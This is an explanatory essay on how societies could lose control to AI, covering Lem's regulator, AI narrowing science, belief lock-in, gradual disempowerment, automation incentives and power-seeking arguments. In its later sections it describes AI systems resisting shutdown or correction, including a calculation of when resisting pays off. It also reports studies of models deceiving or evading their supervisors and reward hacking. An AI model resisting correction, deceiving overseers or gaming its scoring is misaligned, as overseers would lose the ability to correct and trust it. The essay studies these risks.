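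A trial in people would have been more likely to reveal the effect. Thirty percent of the women with the first gene would have had partners with the second, so women with the first gene would have had 30% fewer children on average than other women. But such a trial takes years, and the board would have needed a reason to run it. The board could not have tested every combination in advance, since a thousand medicines make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three.

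The regulator contains no information about genes, only a correlation between use of the medicine and slower growth. It has reported that correlation to the board, so the example involves no deception. An engineer who could read every step of its calculations would have learned nothing more, because nobody knew the relevant fact about human biology. The example is therefore weaker evidence for the danger of opaque machines than it seems. The harm comes mainly from a society too complicated for the machine to model or the board to understand.

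The regulator does have aims. When the board blocks one way, it finds another, so by the test given earlier it aims at a stable standard of living, as its program requires, and at slower population growth as a means to it. It ends up determining how many people will be born, though it doesn't aim at power or at evading the board. Lem suggested that after a century of such regulation, every sixth child might have a short tail, or average intelligence might have fallen because clever people are harder to regulate. The examples are deliberately absurd, and it's hard to imagine a programmer thinking to forbid either result.

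### The safety brake

Lem expected even a more watchful board to fail, because few of the regulator's measures would be as blatant as a drug in the water supply, and the board would usually not know whether to stop them. If it rarely stopped measures, most of the harmful ones would get through. Stopping them often would make regulation pointless, and a society that had come to depend on regulation would fall into chaos.

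Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the regulator takes 10,000 measures a year and that 100 of them do serious hidden harm. A board that can investigate 200 thoroughly, and picks them at random, will find two of the harmful ones on average. The board could instead stop every measure that a quick check flags as suspicious. If the check flags 90% of the harmful measures and 20% of the harmless ones, the board will stop 90 harmful measures and 1,980 harmless ones, or 22 mistakes for every success, and the economy will lose about a fifth of its regulation.

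A better check would ease the dilemma by improving both figures. The dilemma is also milder when a measure is easy to undo, because the board can allow it in one province and watch what happens. That approach suits the medicine poorly, because an altered gene stays in the population after people stop taking the pills.

Even a board that knew what each measure would do might not act in everyone's interest. Lem remarked that in the United States of his day such a board would have blocked free health care, much as political opponents had blocked President Kennedy's plans. None of these difficulties depends on the speed of machines, which worried Wiener. They could arise even if Lem's regulator took decades over its work.

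### Whether advice alone is safer

Lem concluded that a ruling machine was possible but undesirable. It could choose only among the states that a society's existing arrangements allow. If some of those arrangements could not be changed, force might be the only way to keep the society stable. The machine would also have to limit what it told people to what they needed for their own part in the system, whereas people want to know about the whole. A society's goals also change, so a regulator that suited it at first could later work against it. Lem was happy for scientists to use black boxes to study questions too complex for people, as long as the decision and the plan of action stayed "in human hands".

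His own example casts doubt on whether that is enough, because the board could have stopped the medicine but let it through. The result would be much the same if the regulator could only give advice. It would recommend a subsidy for a medicine that prevents tooth decay, and ministers would agree because healthy teeth are a good thing. Suppose they accepted ten such recommendations, each for a sound reason, and each lowered births by 1%. Births would fall by almost 10%, even though the ministers had never made a decision about births.

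Scientists who take advice from AI face a similar difficulty. The 2026 framework *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* starts from the point that no one can observe whether a person really chose a question that an AI ranked first. It therefore recommends that a named researcher take responsibility for each question pursued, endorse it for reasons they can state, and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. These rules are sensible, but the ministers could satisfy them all, since they would have an honest reason for every subsidy.

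A machine that only advises leaves people with powers that a ruling machine would take away. They can ask for other options, consult a second adviser that works differently, or refuse to act on a correlation until someone has explained it. The arrangement works only if they use these powers well. Majewski finds in Lem's thought a utopian liberalism that assumes human rationality, but busy ministers may take the first option on the list.

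When people usually follow an adviser's recommendations, the test for aims can show whether the adviser is directing events or only influencing them. If ministers reject the medicine and the adviser's later recommendations keep bringing births down by other means, it is steering the birth rate. If births instead return to their old level and stay there, the adviser only influenced the rate.

A system could come to steer a society in this way by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers software that recommends content and is scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The software could score well by learning what users like, as its developers intend, or by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict. The paper's term for a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the population it deals with is "auto-induced distributional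 shift". The incentive to change users can stay hidden for a long time, with the software behaving as if it had no such incentive, until a change in the training method brings it out.

### AI tools and the range of scientific topics

Science offers some of the best measurements of a collective outcome that AI may have changed without anyone choosing it. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers that had used AI from their titles and abstracts. The model identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

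To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates that place papers on similar subjects close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, found the centre of the group, and measured the distance to the paper furthest from it. They repeated this 1,000 times and did the same for papers without AI. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. It was shorter in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about two hundred subfields. This measure is fragile because it depends on one outlying paper, but the AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure based on the whole distribution.

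Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22% less when that work had used AI. For example, if ten such papers would normally have nine citations among themselves, a 22% reduction would leave about seven. They describe the result as "lonely crowds" of researchers around popular topics.

AI seems to benefit individual scientists. Those who used it published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who adopt it concentrate on those areas. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority explained almost none of the pattern.

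The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers. Science as a whole could hardly have narrowed by that much, since fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI. It would narrow only if scientists who adopted AI abandoned other topics and nobody else took over those topics. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and that their method misses any use of AI that authors did not mention.

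Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, found a similar pattern in the same database using a different method. They sorted 227 million works from 1960 to 2024 into 46 fields. In most fields, the five most popular topics made up a share about 20 percentage points higher among works that used AI than among the rest. They give this a milder interpretation, which is that researchers have so far applied AI to the few topics it fits and left most of its possible uses untried.

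AI can also push research the other way. In July 2021, scientists gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2, an AI model. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins whose structure was already known, but found no such shift so far in early drug development. The increase fits the explanation from data, because AlphaFold2 supplied information where it had been missing.

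It also suggests that AI influenced the direction of science in these cases without steering it. Many of the AI methods that Hao and colleagues counted, such as programs that sort images, don't recommend research topics. Scientists chose the topics, influenced by career pressures and the data available. If a government paid for data on a neglected question, researchers would probably move toward it, and the tools would do nothing to bring them back.

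AI systems that propose research questions come closer to Lem's adviser. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used five kinds of research agent and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same area and stayed much closer to the agents' starting literature than later human work did. The experiment shows what kind of advice such systems would give, but not what scientists would do with it. The narrowness may also be temporary. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* raises the possibility that more capable systems could deliberately vary their assumptions and methods. Science might then be more diverse, but the range of questions it explored would depend even more on AI.

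### Feedback between language models and beliefs

A language model learns from what people write and prefer, and people learn from what the model tells them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could lock a whole population into a false belief, and supports the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

The mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps making independent measurements, which are noisy but correct on average. The AI combines everyone's current opinion and broadcasts the result, and each person combines the broadcast with their own measurements. People mistakenly treat the broadcast as fresh evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions. They count the same evidence twice, report the result to the AI, and count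 it again.

Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's opinion and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means that they trust the other's opinion as much as their own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

and certain to reach it otherwise. The left-hand side is the factor by which an old opinion gains weight each time it goes round the loop. At 1.1, its weight grows about 117-fold in fifty rounds, while the evidence from new measurements grows only in proportion to time. Early errors therefore swamp everything that people learn later, and everyone becomes more and more confident.

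With a hundred people, both weights need only exceed 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. But it is weak only if the AI's trust in each person stays the same as the group grows. If the AI took a simple average, giving each of the N − 1 people a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition would become λ₂ > 1, and people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less. They also note that fact-checking, and abilities that AI acquires without human data, would counteract the loop.

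In the simulation, a small language model played 100 people with opinions on each of four disputed questions from the online forum Reddit. The same model also played an authority that saw all the opinions and broadcast a summary of them. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On one question, the simulated people began in two opposed camps, and after 200 rounds almost all of them were at the same point on the scale. But they trusted the authority because they were instructed to, and they had no new evidence that might have changed their minds.

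The real conversations came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 exchanges between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in what users wrote, especially about morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster when a version trained on more recent human data replaces an older one. On their main measure, this happened at all three replacements they could examine.

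The rest of the evidence is mixed. Over the whole period, the variety of ideas on those subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They are not certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. People may use a new version for different tasks, and what they type to a chatbot is an imperfect guide to what they believe.

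At most, the conversations show that AI influenced what people wrote. The mathematical model describes a more serious problem, in which people can no longer correct a mistake by gathering evidence. Even in the model, though, the AI doesn't favor any particular answer, and the belief people settle on depends on chance errors in the early measurements. If training rewarded the AI for some effect on its users, such as making them more predictable, the feedback loop would instead push people toward that effect.

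## How many separate delegations could add up to loss of control

Lem's regulator ran a whole economy, but AI could also come to direct a society through thousands of systems that each do one limited job. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen even if AI improves only a little at a time and no system ever seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have had influence because institutions needed them, and that even formal means of control, such as votes and purchases, have worked largely for this reason. If machines become cheaper or better than people in almost every role, institutions can grow without meeting human needs, and votes and purchases may give people much less control.

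### The economy, culture and the state

People influence the economy both as workers and as customers. Workers can strike or quit, and because most households spend wages, companies make what wage earners want. As AI takes over more work, wages become a smaller part of total income, and more spending comes from the owners of AI and from companies buying from one another. Production then shifts toward what those buyers want, such as chips and electricity. If AI also chooses suppliers and investments, people have less say in those decisions too. They might still be richer than before. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need.

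*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will probably compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants, rather than against companies run by AI. It also points out that deferring to an AI is not in itself disempowering, since a patient who follows good advice from a machine may get exactly what they want. People lose control later, if they have become so marginal that what they want no longer affects how the system runs.

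Culture has been tied to people because ideas and customs have needed human minds to carry them. A belief that quickly ruins everyone who adopts it has trouble spreading, because it runs out of carriers. This restraint is loose, as the long popularity of smoking shows, but it has kept culture roughly compatible with human survival. AI can now write stories, recommend them and keep people company, and AI systems could eventually make up a large part of the audience. Which ideas spread would then depend more on what these systems produce and select, and less on whether the ideas are good for people.

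A government that depends on taxing its citizens has a reason to keep them productive and to bargain with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little reason to represent its citizens. Oil wealth offers a partial comparison, since several governments that depend on it give their people little say. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. Rulers also depend on soldiers, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, whereas automated forces might not.

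*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of politics. It defends "A-corps", a proposed legal form for companies run by AI, against the charge that they would speed up disempowerment, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A determined majority could use this power to restrict AI tomorrow, but it depends on representatives who understand their choices and officials who can carry out a decision that their AI systems advise against. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a future in which elections continue but representatives merely ratify what AI systems recommend.

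A society might use one domain to protect the others, for instance by taxing automation to preserve jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection would weaken as AI spread. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. A public that relies on AI for news and companionship may be less inclined to support restrictions, and a government that relies on AI companies for revenue has less reason to impose them. With fewer restrictions, the companies grow and have more to spend. Each step is plausible, but the argument holds only if these effects outweigh the opposition that lost jobs would provoke.

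### Five decisions in a row

A simple model shows why a society might not feel much effect until delegation is far advanced. Suppose a bakery's loan depends on five decisions: which businesses to invite to apply, how to rate the bakery's credit, whether to approve the loan, what interest to charge, and whether the bank has treated the bakery fairly. If AI makes a fraction p of such decisions, and each decision is independent of the others, the chance that AI makes all five is p⁵.

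| Share of decisions delegated | No human in any of the five, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% | 0% | 80% |
| 95% | 77% | 75% | 95% |

When AI makes half the decisions, a human is still involved in 97% of loans. Raising AI's share from 80% to 95% removes people from more loans than raising it from 50% to 80%.

The share of loans that involve no human decision also depends on how the human decisions are distributed, which the independence assumption ignores. The highest figures in the table apply if AI makes either all five decisions about a loan or none. Some clustering is likely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who expect automated companies to prefer automated partners. If half the banks delegated every decision and the other half delegated 60%, the average would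 still be 80%, but 54% of loans would involve no human decision, compared with 33% under independence.

A law could instead require lenders to spread human decisions evenly across loans. With 80% of decisions delegated, there is one human decision for every loan, so the law could ensure that each loan gets one. With 95% delegated, there is only one for every four loans, so at least three-quarters of loans have none, however the law distributes them.

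In the model, a decision also counts as human whenever a person formally makes it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people who have no incentive to check an AI's recommendation tend to accept it, even when their own judgement would have been better. If half of the remaining human decisions are approvals of this kind, a nominal delegation rate of 80% is really 90%, and the chance that a loan involves no human judgement rises from 33% to 59%.

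However, people can control lending without taking part in any individual loan decision. The bank's directors might decide what kinds of business to support, study the results each quarter and change the system if they dislike what they find. The figures therefore measure how often people take part in particular outcomes. They would indicate a loss of control only if people also delegated decisions about the rules. That could happen in the same way, because the directors' quarterly review is also a chain of steps. Someone has to choose the statistics, explain the trends, list the options, forecast their effects and pick one, and an AI could do the first four.

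### Why each delegation can make sense

A manager who hands a task to AI usually has a good reason, such as lower costs or fewer mistakes, and may also fear that rivals will do it first. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how competition can lead companies to automate more than is good even for their owners.

In their model, N identical firms each choose what fraction α of their jobs to give to AI. Replacing a worker saves a firm s. But laid-off workers spend less, which costs the whole industry ℓ in sales for each job. Jobs also become steadily harder to automate, at a rate k. Because the firms share the market equally, a firm that automates a job bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest. Each firm therefore does best to automate up to

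α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

whatever the others do. If the firms could act together to maximise their joint profit, each would count the full loss and stop at

α = (s − ℓ)/k

Suppose a worker costs 100 and an AI doing the same job costs 30, so s is 70. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these proportions as an illustration. With an invented k of 140, firms acting together would profit most by automating 25% of jobs. Two competing firms would each automate 37.5%, and ten would each automate 47.5%. Automation would raise profit by about 4.4 per original job if the firms cooperated, but by only 0.8 if ten firms competed. A very large number of competing firms would automate about half the jobs and gain almost no profit from doing so.

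Every firm in the model can foresee all this, but foresight doesn't prevent it. A voluntary agreement to limit automation would fail, since each firm would gain by breaking it. Better AI makes the problem worse, because every firm automates further to take customers from rivals who are doing the same. Of the remedies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that rival firms lose when the job is automated, fully corrects the incentive.

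The model is about jobs, though, and its logic applies only partly to authority, since a company can replace all its clerks while its directors go on deciding everything. A firm that lets AI decide gains speed, while society as a whole loses people who know how to decide without AI. But a monopolist in the model shows restraint because it bears all the lost sales itself. It doesn't have to pay for a decline in human judgement, so even a company without rivals might delegate too much.

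Some evidence suggests that executives see the pressure this way. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Such statements are weak evidence of why companies cut jobs, because a company that hired too many people may prefer to credit AI.

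Competition also works against human review of AI decisions. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) summarises a 2025 model by Bastani and Cachon in which the cost of paying people to check an AI rises as the AI improves. Suppose that checking a decision properly takes effort worth $1, and the checker earns a bonus only for catching a mistake. If one decision in ten is wrong, the bonus must be at least $10 to make the effort worthwhile. If one in a thousand is wrong, it must be at least $1,000. A checker who is offered less will approve decisions without reading them. The paper proposes a payment scheme that keeps people working at a finite cost even when the AI is almost perfect. This may solve the problem, but only if companies are willing to pay for the checking.

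Skill declines for a similar reason. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people learn by handling cases where the AI fails and forget when they leave cases to it. To keep their skill constant, people must work a share of all cases equal to

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If learning is twenty times as fast as forgetting, people need to work 20% of cases when the AI fails one time in five. When it fails one time in a hundred, they need to work 83%. A company that bought the AI to save labour would hardly pay for that. The result is less severe if people also learn from checking correct answers, and it disappears if they learn just as much from those as from failures.

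They may in fact learn less. *The Institutional Window* cites a 2023 experiment in which an AI's suggestion could lower the share of medical images that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) sums up the problem as "Oversight degrades the overseer". People are most needed in rare emergencies, which they are least prepared to handle because automation has given them so little practice.

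Sahoo describes how these pressures build on one another in government. Institutions bypass human deliberation because they see it as slow and expensive. Officials then get less practice and experts leave, so human deliberation gets worse, which strengthens the case for bypassing it. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people gain formal rights to contest decisions and protected attention for important problems. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't predict actual dates. The more useful result is that a right to contest decisions does little good once nobody has the skill to use it.

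### Whether ownership would preserve control

The history of Europe's aristocracy gives reason to doubt that people would stay in charge if AI did all the work, even if they owned the companies and lived on the profits. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowning families held much of the wealth and dominated politics. Over the next one or two centuries they became a minor force, in many countries without violent upheaval. Factories, mines and railways created new kinds of capital that grew much faster than the value of farmland, and much of the gain went to newcomers.

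The same could happen to owners of today's capital if most of the growth occurs in new AI-run businesses. Buying a share of everything might not prevent this, because no investor can buy into every new company early, and the most profitable ones may need little outside money. AI systems would therefore come to control some wealth, which they could reinvest.

How fast this would dilute human ownership depends on how much wealth passes to AI systems. Suppose people own everything at first, and AI systems keep a fraction f of the growth on human-owned capital each time the economy doubles. If the AI systems' own capital grows at the same rate as the economy, people's share falls by a factor of 1 − f/2 at every doubling. With f at 30%, people own only 44% after five doublings. With f at 1%, their share takes 138 doublings to halve, which is an impossible amount of growth. Dilution is therefore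 a serious threat only if AI systems keep a large fraction of the growth. It also requires AI systems to hold wealth of their own, which no country's law clearly allows today.

But people could lose control without losing ownership. Shareholders already have little say in how a large company runs, because its managers know far more about it and think about it every day, while an investor with stakes in thousands of companies gives little attention to any of them. AI managers would widen that gap, since they could work faster than any owner could follow, in industries that few people understand. Owners might keep the right to dismiss these managers, but the owners would need to know when to use that right and have someone better to appoint.

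The aristocracy is an imperfect precedent because the people who displaced it had ambitions of their own. AI systems that faithfully pursued their owners' interests would have no reason to build up separate fortunes. Even so, the owners would depend on the systems' loyalty, and their legal title would give them little additional protection.

### Losing control to a benevolent AI, or to collapse

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people would lose their autonomy even if AI acted in humanity's best interests. As AI improves, it reaches a tipping point where relying on human decisions no longer makes sense, because anyone who insists on deciding for themselves gets a worse result. Institutions then begin to prefer the AI's decisions as well. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, by contrast, the harm comes from institutions that no longer serve human interests.

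Krook compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the affairs of a person it considers incapable. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021 while still touring the world. Krook's closest present-day example is driving. One study of insurance claims found that Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Krook asks whether a car that must put preventing harm first would drive someone to a friend's birthday party on a stormy night.

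The driving case is persuasive because almost everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better. Many choices about a society's direction have no such agreed measure. An AI might perfectly predict the effects of a shorter working week, but that would not settle how much income people should give up for leisure. The tipping point is therefore easier to imagine for choices about means than for choices about ends. A society could let AI decide the means to ends that people set, if people stayed practised enough at making choices to know what they wanted. Krook doubts they would, citing a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. The survey can't show which caused the other.

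In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another gradual process, the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms could wear away a society's resilience until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk focuses instead on one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence.

In her example, set in 2040, fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this is fatal on its own, but then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

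Kasirzadeh describes institutions that stop working, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may work very well without people. The two outcomes need different evidence, because rising productivity would be reassuring about a collapse but might be a warning of the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe. A collapse would also not be a singularity in the control sense, since AI could not direct civilisation after bringing down the electricity supply. The years before a collapse might be more relevant, because a public that has lost faith in its institutions may be more willing to let AI replace them.

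Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This makes a global collapse more plausible, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild. The world economy began to recover from the pandemic fairly quickly.

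### Backlash and the "social singularity"

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that these scenarios leave little room for people to fight back. Jedlička concentrates on Kulveit and colleagues and on Kasirzadeh, and objects that every feedback loop in their scenarios makes things worse. Real societies also have balancing feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. For example, voters angry about lost jobs can elect politicians to restrict automation.

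People have often reacted to new technology this way. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička admits that these revolts had little lasting effect, but thinks today's opponents may be better placed because AI threatens skilled professionals who know how to organise. People are already trying to slow or reverse the use of AI. Their beliefs about AI may matter as much as its actual effects, since workers who blame AI for layoffs will oppose it even if bad management was the real cause.

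Jedlička imagines two hostile camps. "AI-loyalists" depend on the industry for their living or are attached to AI companions, and "anti-AI radicals" have lost work, status or independence. A helpful AI that constantly tells people what to do might provoke what psychologists call "reactance", the urge to resist when something threatens a valued freedom. Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would arrive everywhere at the same time, because the conflict would differ from place to place. The European Union's strong labour protections might soften the shock, and the Chinese government could slow the use of AI by decree.

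The paper's main new idea is the "social singularity", by which Jedlička means a break in social development that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity, whether or not one ever arrives. The reaction has to be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest or regulatory delay is not enough. A prediction of runaway AI could then help prevent what it predicts, much as a warning about a dangerous road can prevent an accident. The social singularity is almost the opposite of a singularity understood as loss of control, since people would cause the break and might use it to keep or regain control. But a failed revolt might strengthen those in power for decades.

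The criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose scenario includes protests, riots and wars. But these only hasten the collapse, and nobody manages to change course, so Jedlička is right that balancing feedback is missing. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. Their best reply to Jedlička is that resistance has always depended on the human participation that AI would replace. Strikers can stop a factory because it needs them, and a revolution usually succeeds when soldiers refuse to suppress it. If AI does the work and guards the buildings, people may be just as angry but have much less power to act. Uneven adoption may not help for long either, because companies and countries that hold back could lose ground to those that adopt AI.

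This reply makes timing crucial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people do 90% of a country's essential work, that the figure falls by five percentage points a year, and that a general strike can succeed only while it is above 40%. Opponents of AI would then have ten years to act. A backlash that could succeed in the fifth year might fail in the fifteenth, even if it were equally large. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. Kulveit and colleagues would say that the unrest might then come too late to work.

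Both sides allow for a long period of calm, so one would not settle the dispute. Evidence about what happens when people object would be more informative. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions it makes, and how well democratic processes still influence results. If these processes weaken where AI's share is highest, and large protests there repeatedly fail to change how institutions use AI, that would support the gradual account. The support would be stronger if strikes failed more often in heavily automated industries than in similar industries that still depended on people.

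Jedlička's view would gain support if rising delegation regularly led to lasting laws or agreements that brought people back into decisions. The most useful comparison would be between otherwise similar countries that differ in whether they require human decision-makers. If the stricter countries lost investment and then relaxed their rules, competition would be as powerful as Kulveit and colleagues fear. If they kept both their rules and their prosperity for a decade or more, limiting delegation would do less economic harm than the gradual account assumes.

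## Control that AI seeks or that people hand over on purpose

In the gradual scenarios, humans lose control without any AI system seeking power or anyone deciding to give it power. According to an older argument, a capable enough AI would try to gain control even if its builders had given it a harmless goal. More recently, some people who build AI have come to think that humanity will, or should, deliberately put it in charge.

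### The argument that AI would seek control

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care, because it could not win games while it was off. He argued that it would also gather resources, since more computing power would improve its play. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help to achieve almost any final goal.

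The thesis alone doesn't imply that AI will take control. That would happen only if people also built AI more capable than themselves, the AI pursued goals, and those goals were wrong. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, defends all these premises. It concludes that human extinction is the expected result if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. The same premises would also support a milder outcome, in which people survive but an AI directs events.

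MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop at the human level. Within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing a match to the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Enlarging an AI can be as simple as connecting more chips, whereas the birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn from an enormous number of practice games. Mathematics has a similar advantage because computers can check proofs. Feedback from a society is slower and harder to interpret, and thinking faster doesn't make it arrive sooner. AI might therefore take much longer to become good at governing than at mathematics. People face the same delays, though, so this is no reason to expect them to stay ahead.

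The philosopher Leonard Dung adds that competition will lead someone to build such systems even if everyone would be safer without them. This is a prediction about what people will do, and they could act differently. MIRI itself thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe.

MIRI also considers superintelligence very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way. Companies have a commercial reason to build it that way, since customers pay for agents that carry out long tasks and get past obstacles. But the argument depends on the goals being large or open-ended, such as increasing a company's profits indefinitely. A system that aims to finish a tax return by Friday gains little from controlling the tax office, and nothing from still controlling it in ten years. A system that does thousands of short tasks for different users may have no large or open-ended goal, although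 a company might well give it one.

Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. That makes wrong goals possible, but not necessarily likely. The AI researcher Richard Ngo and colleagues give a reason to expect them. During training, people reward the outputs they approve of, so a system may learn to exploit flaws in their judgement. For instance, a coding assistant that earns high marks whenever its code seems to work might learn to write good code, or only code that looks good. However, developers can correct the errors they notice, and language models learn a great deal about human values from the text they train on. The errors that remain might be minor, such as favouring long answers too strongly.

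The claim that power is useful has mathematical support. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, a reinforcement-learning agent does best by keeping a range of options open. For example, a system might be able to let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to bring the highest reward, staying on is the better choice nine times out of ten. But developers don't pick goals at random. They might train a system to accept shutdown whenever people ask for it, and if the training worked, the other nine outcomes would not give it a reason to resist.

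Even a system with the wrong goal would not always resist. Let c be the fraction of its goal that it can expect to achieve if it accepts correction, and q the chance that resistance would succeed. If success secures the whole goal and failure loses all of it, resistance pays only when

q > c

If c is 0.2, a weak system with a 5% chance of success does better to cooperate, while a stronger system with the same goal and a 60% chance does better to resist. Good behaviour in weak systems is therefore poor evidence of how strong ones would behave.

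Resisting correction also falls far short of controlling a civilisation. An agent might have no use for more power once it has secured its own computing resources, or rival systems with different goals might block one another. Dung's final premise is that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended, would try to disempower humanity. That follows only if the benefits to the AI of gaining more power keep outweighing the drawbacks, all the way to disempowering humanity.

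### Evidence from experiments

The argument predicts how future systems would behave, but researchers can look for early signs in present ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviews the quality of that evidence. It defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. It excludes "delegated control", in which a system acts on what it believes people would approve of without waiting for orders, so it does not address control that people give away.

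The reviewers chose 19 studies from 2024 and 2025 and matched them with eight properties that writers on the subject consider important for loss of control. Three reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the property, whether it covered every aspect of it, and whether the result would hold in real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote. They classed a finding as speculative if it received any grade of "insufficient". Otherwise, they classed it as strong evidence if most of its grades were good, and as weak evidence if most called for caution. They then considered how stricter or more lenient graders might have judged the studies.

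| Property | Strict graders | The reviewers | Lenient graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency (planning and acting without help) | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Persuasion, self-preservation, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring), goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from correct scoring) | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
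| Autonomous replication (copying itself without help) | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

The review also rates loss of control overall as "weakly plausible". This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. No study provided strong evidence that a model had any of the properties. The only strong evidence was negative and came from an experiment in which models failed tests of situational awareness.

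In several studies, models misled or worked around the people or software supervising them. But the scenarios were often artificial. One study tested 16 models in crises where a model could preserve its goal only by acting harmfully, so the models may have been solving a puzzle or playing a role. In another, the behaviour became much less common when researchers removed explicit information about a threat to the model's values. The selection also favoured influential studies, which probably gave striking results too much weight. The evidence was weak despite this bias, which makes its weakness more telling.

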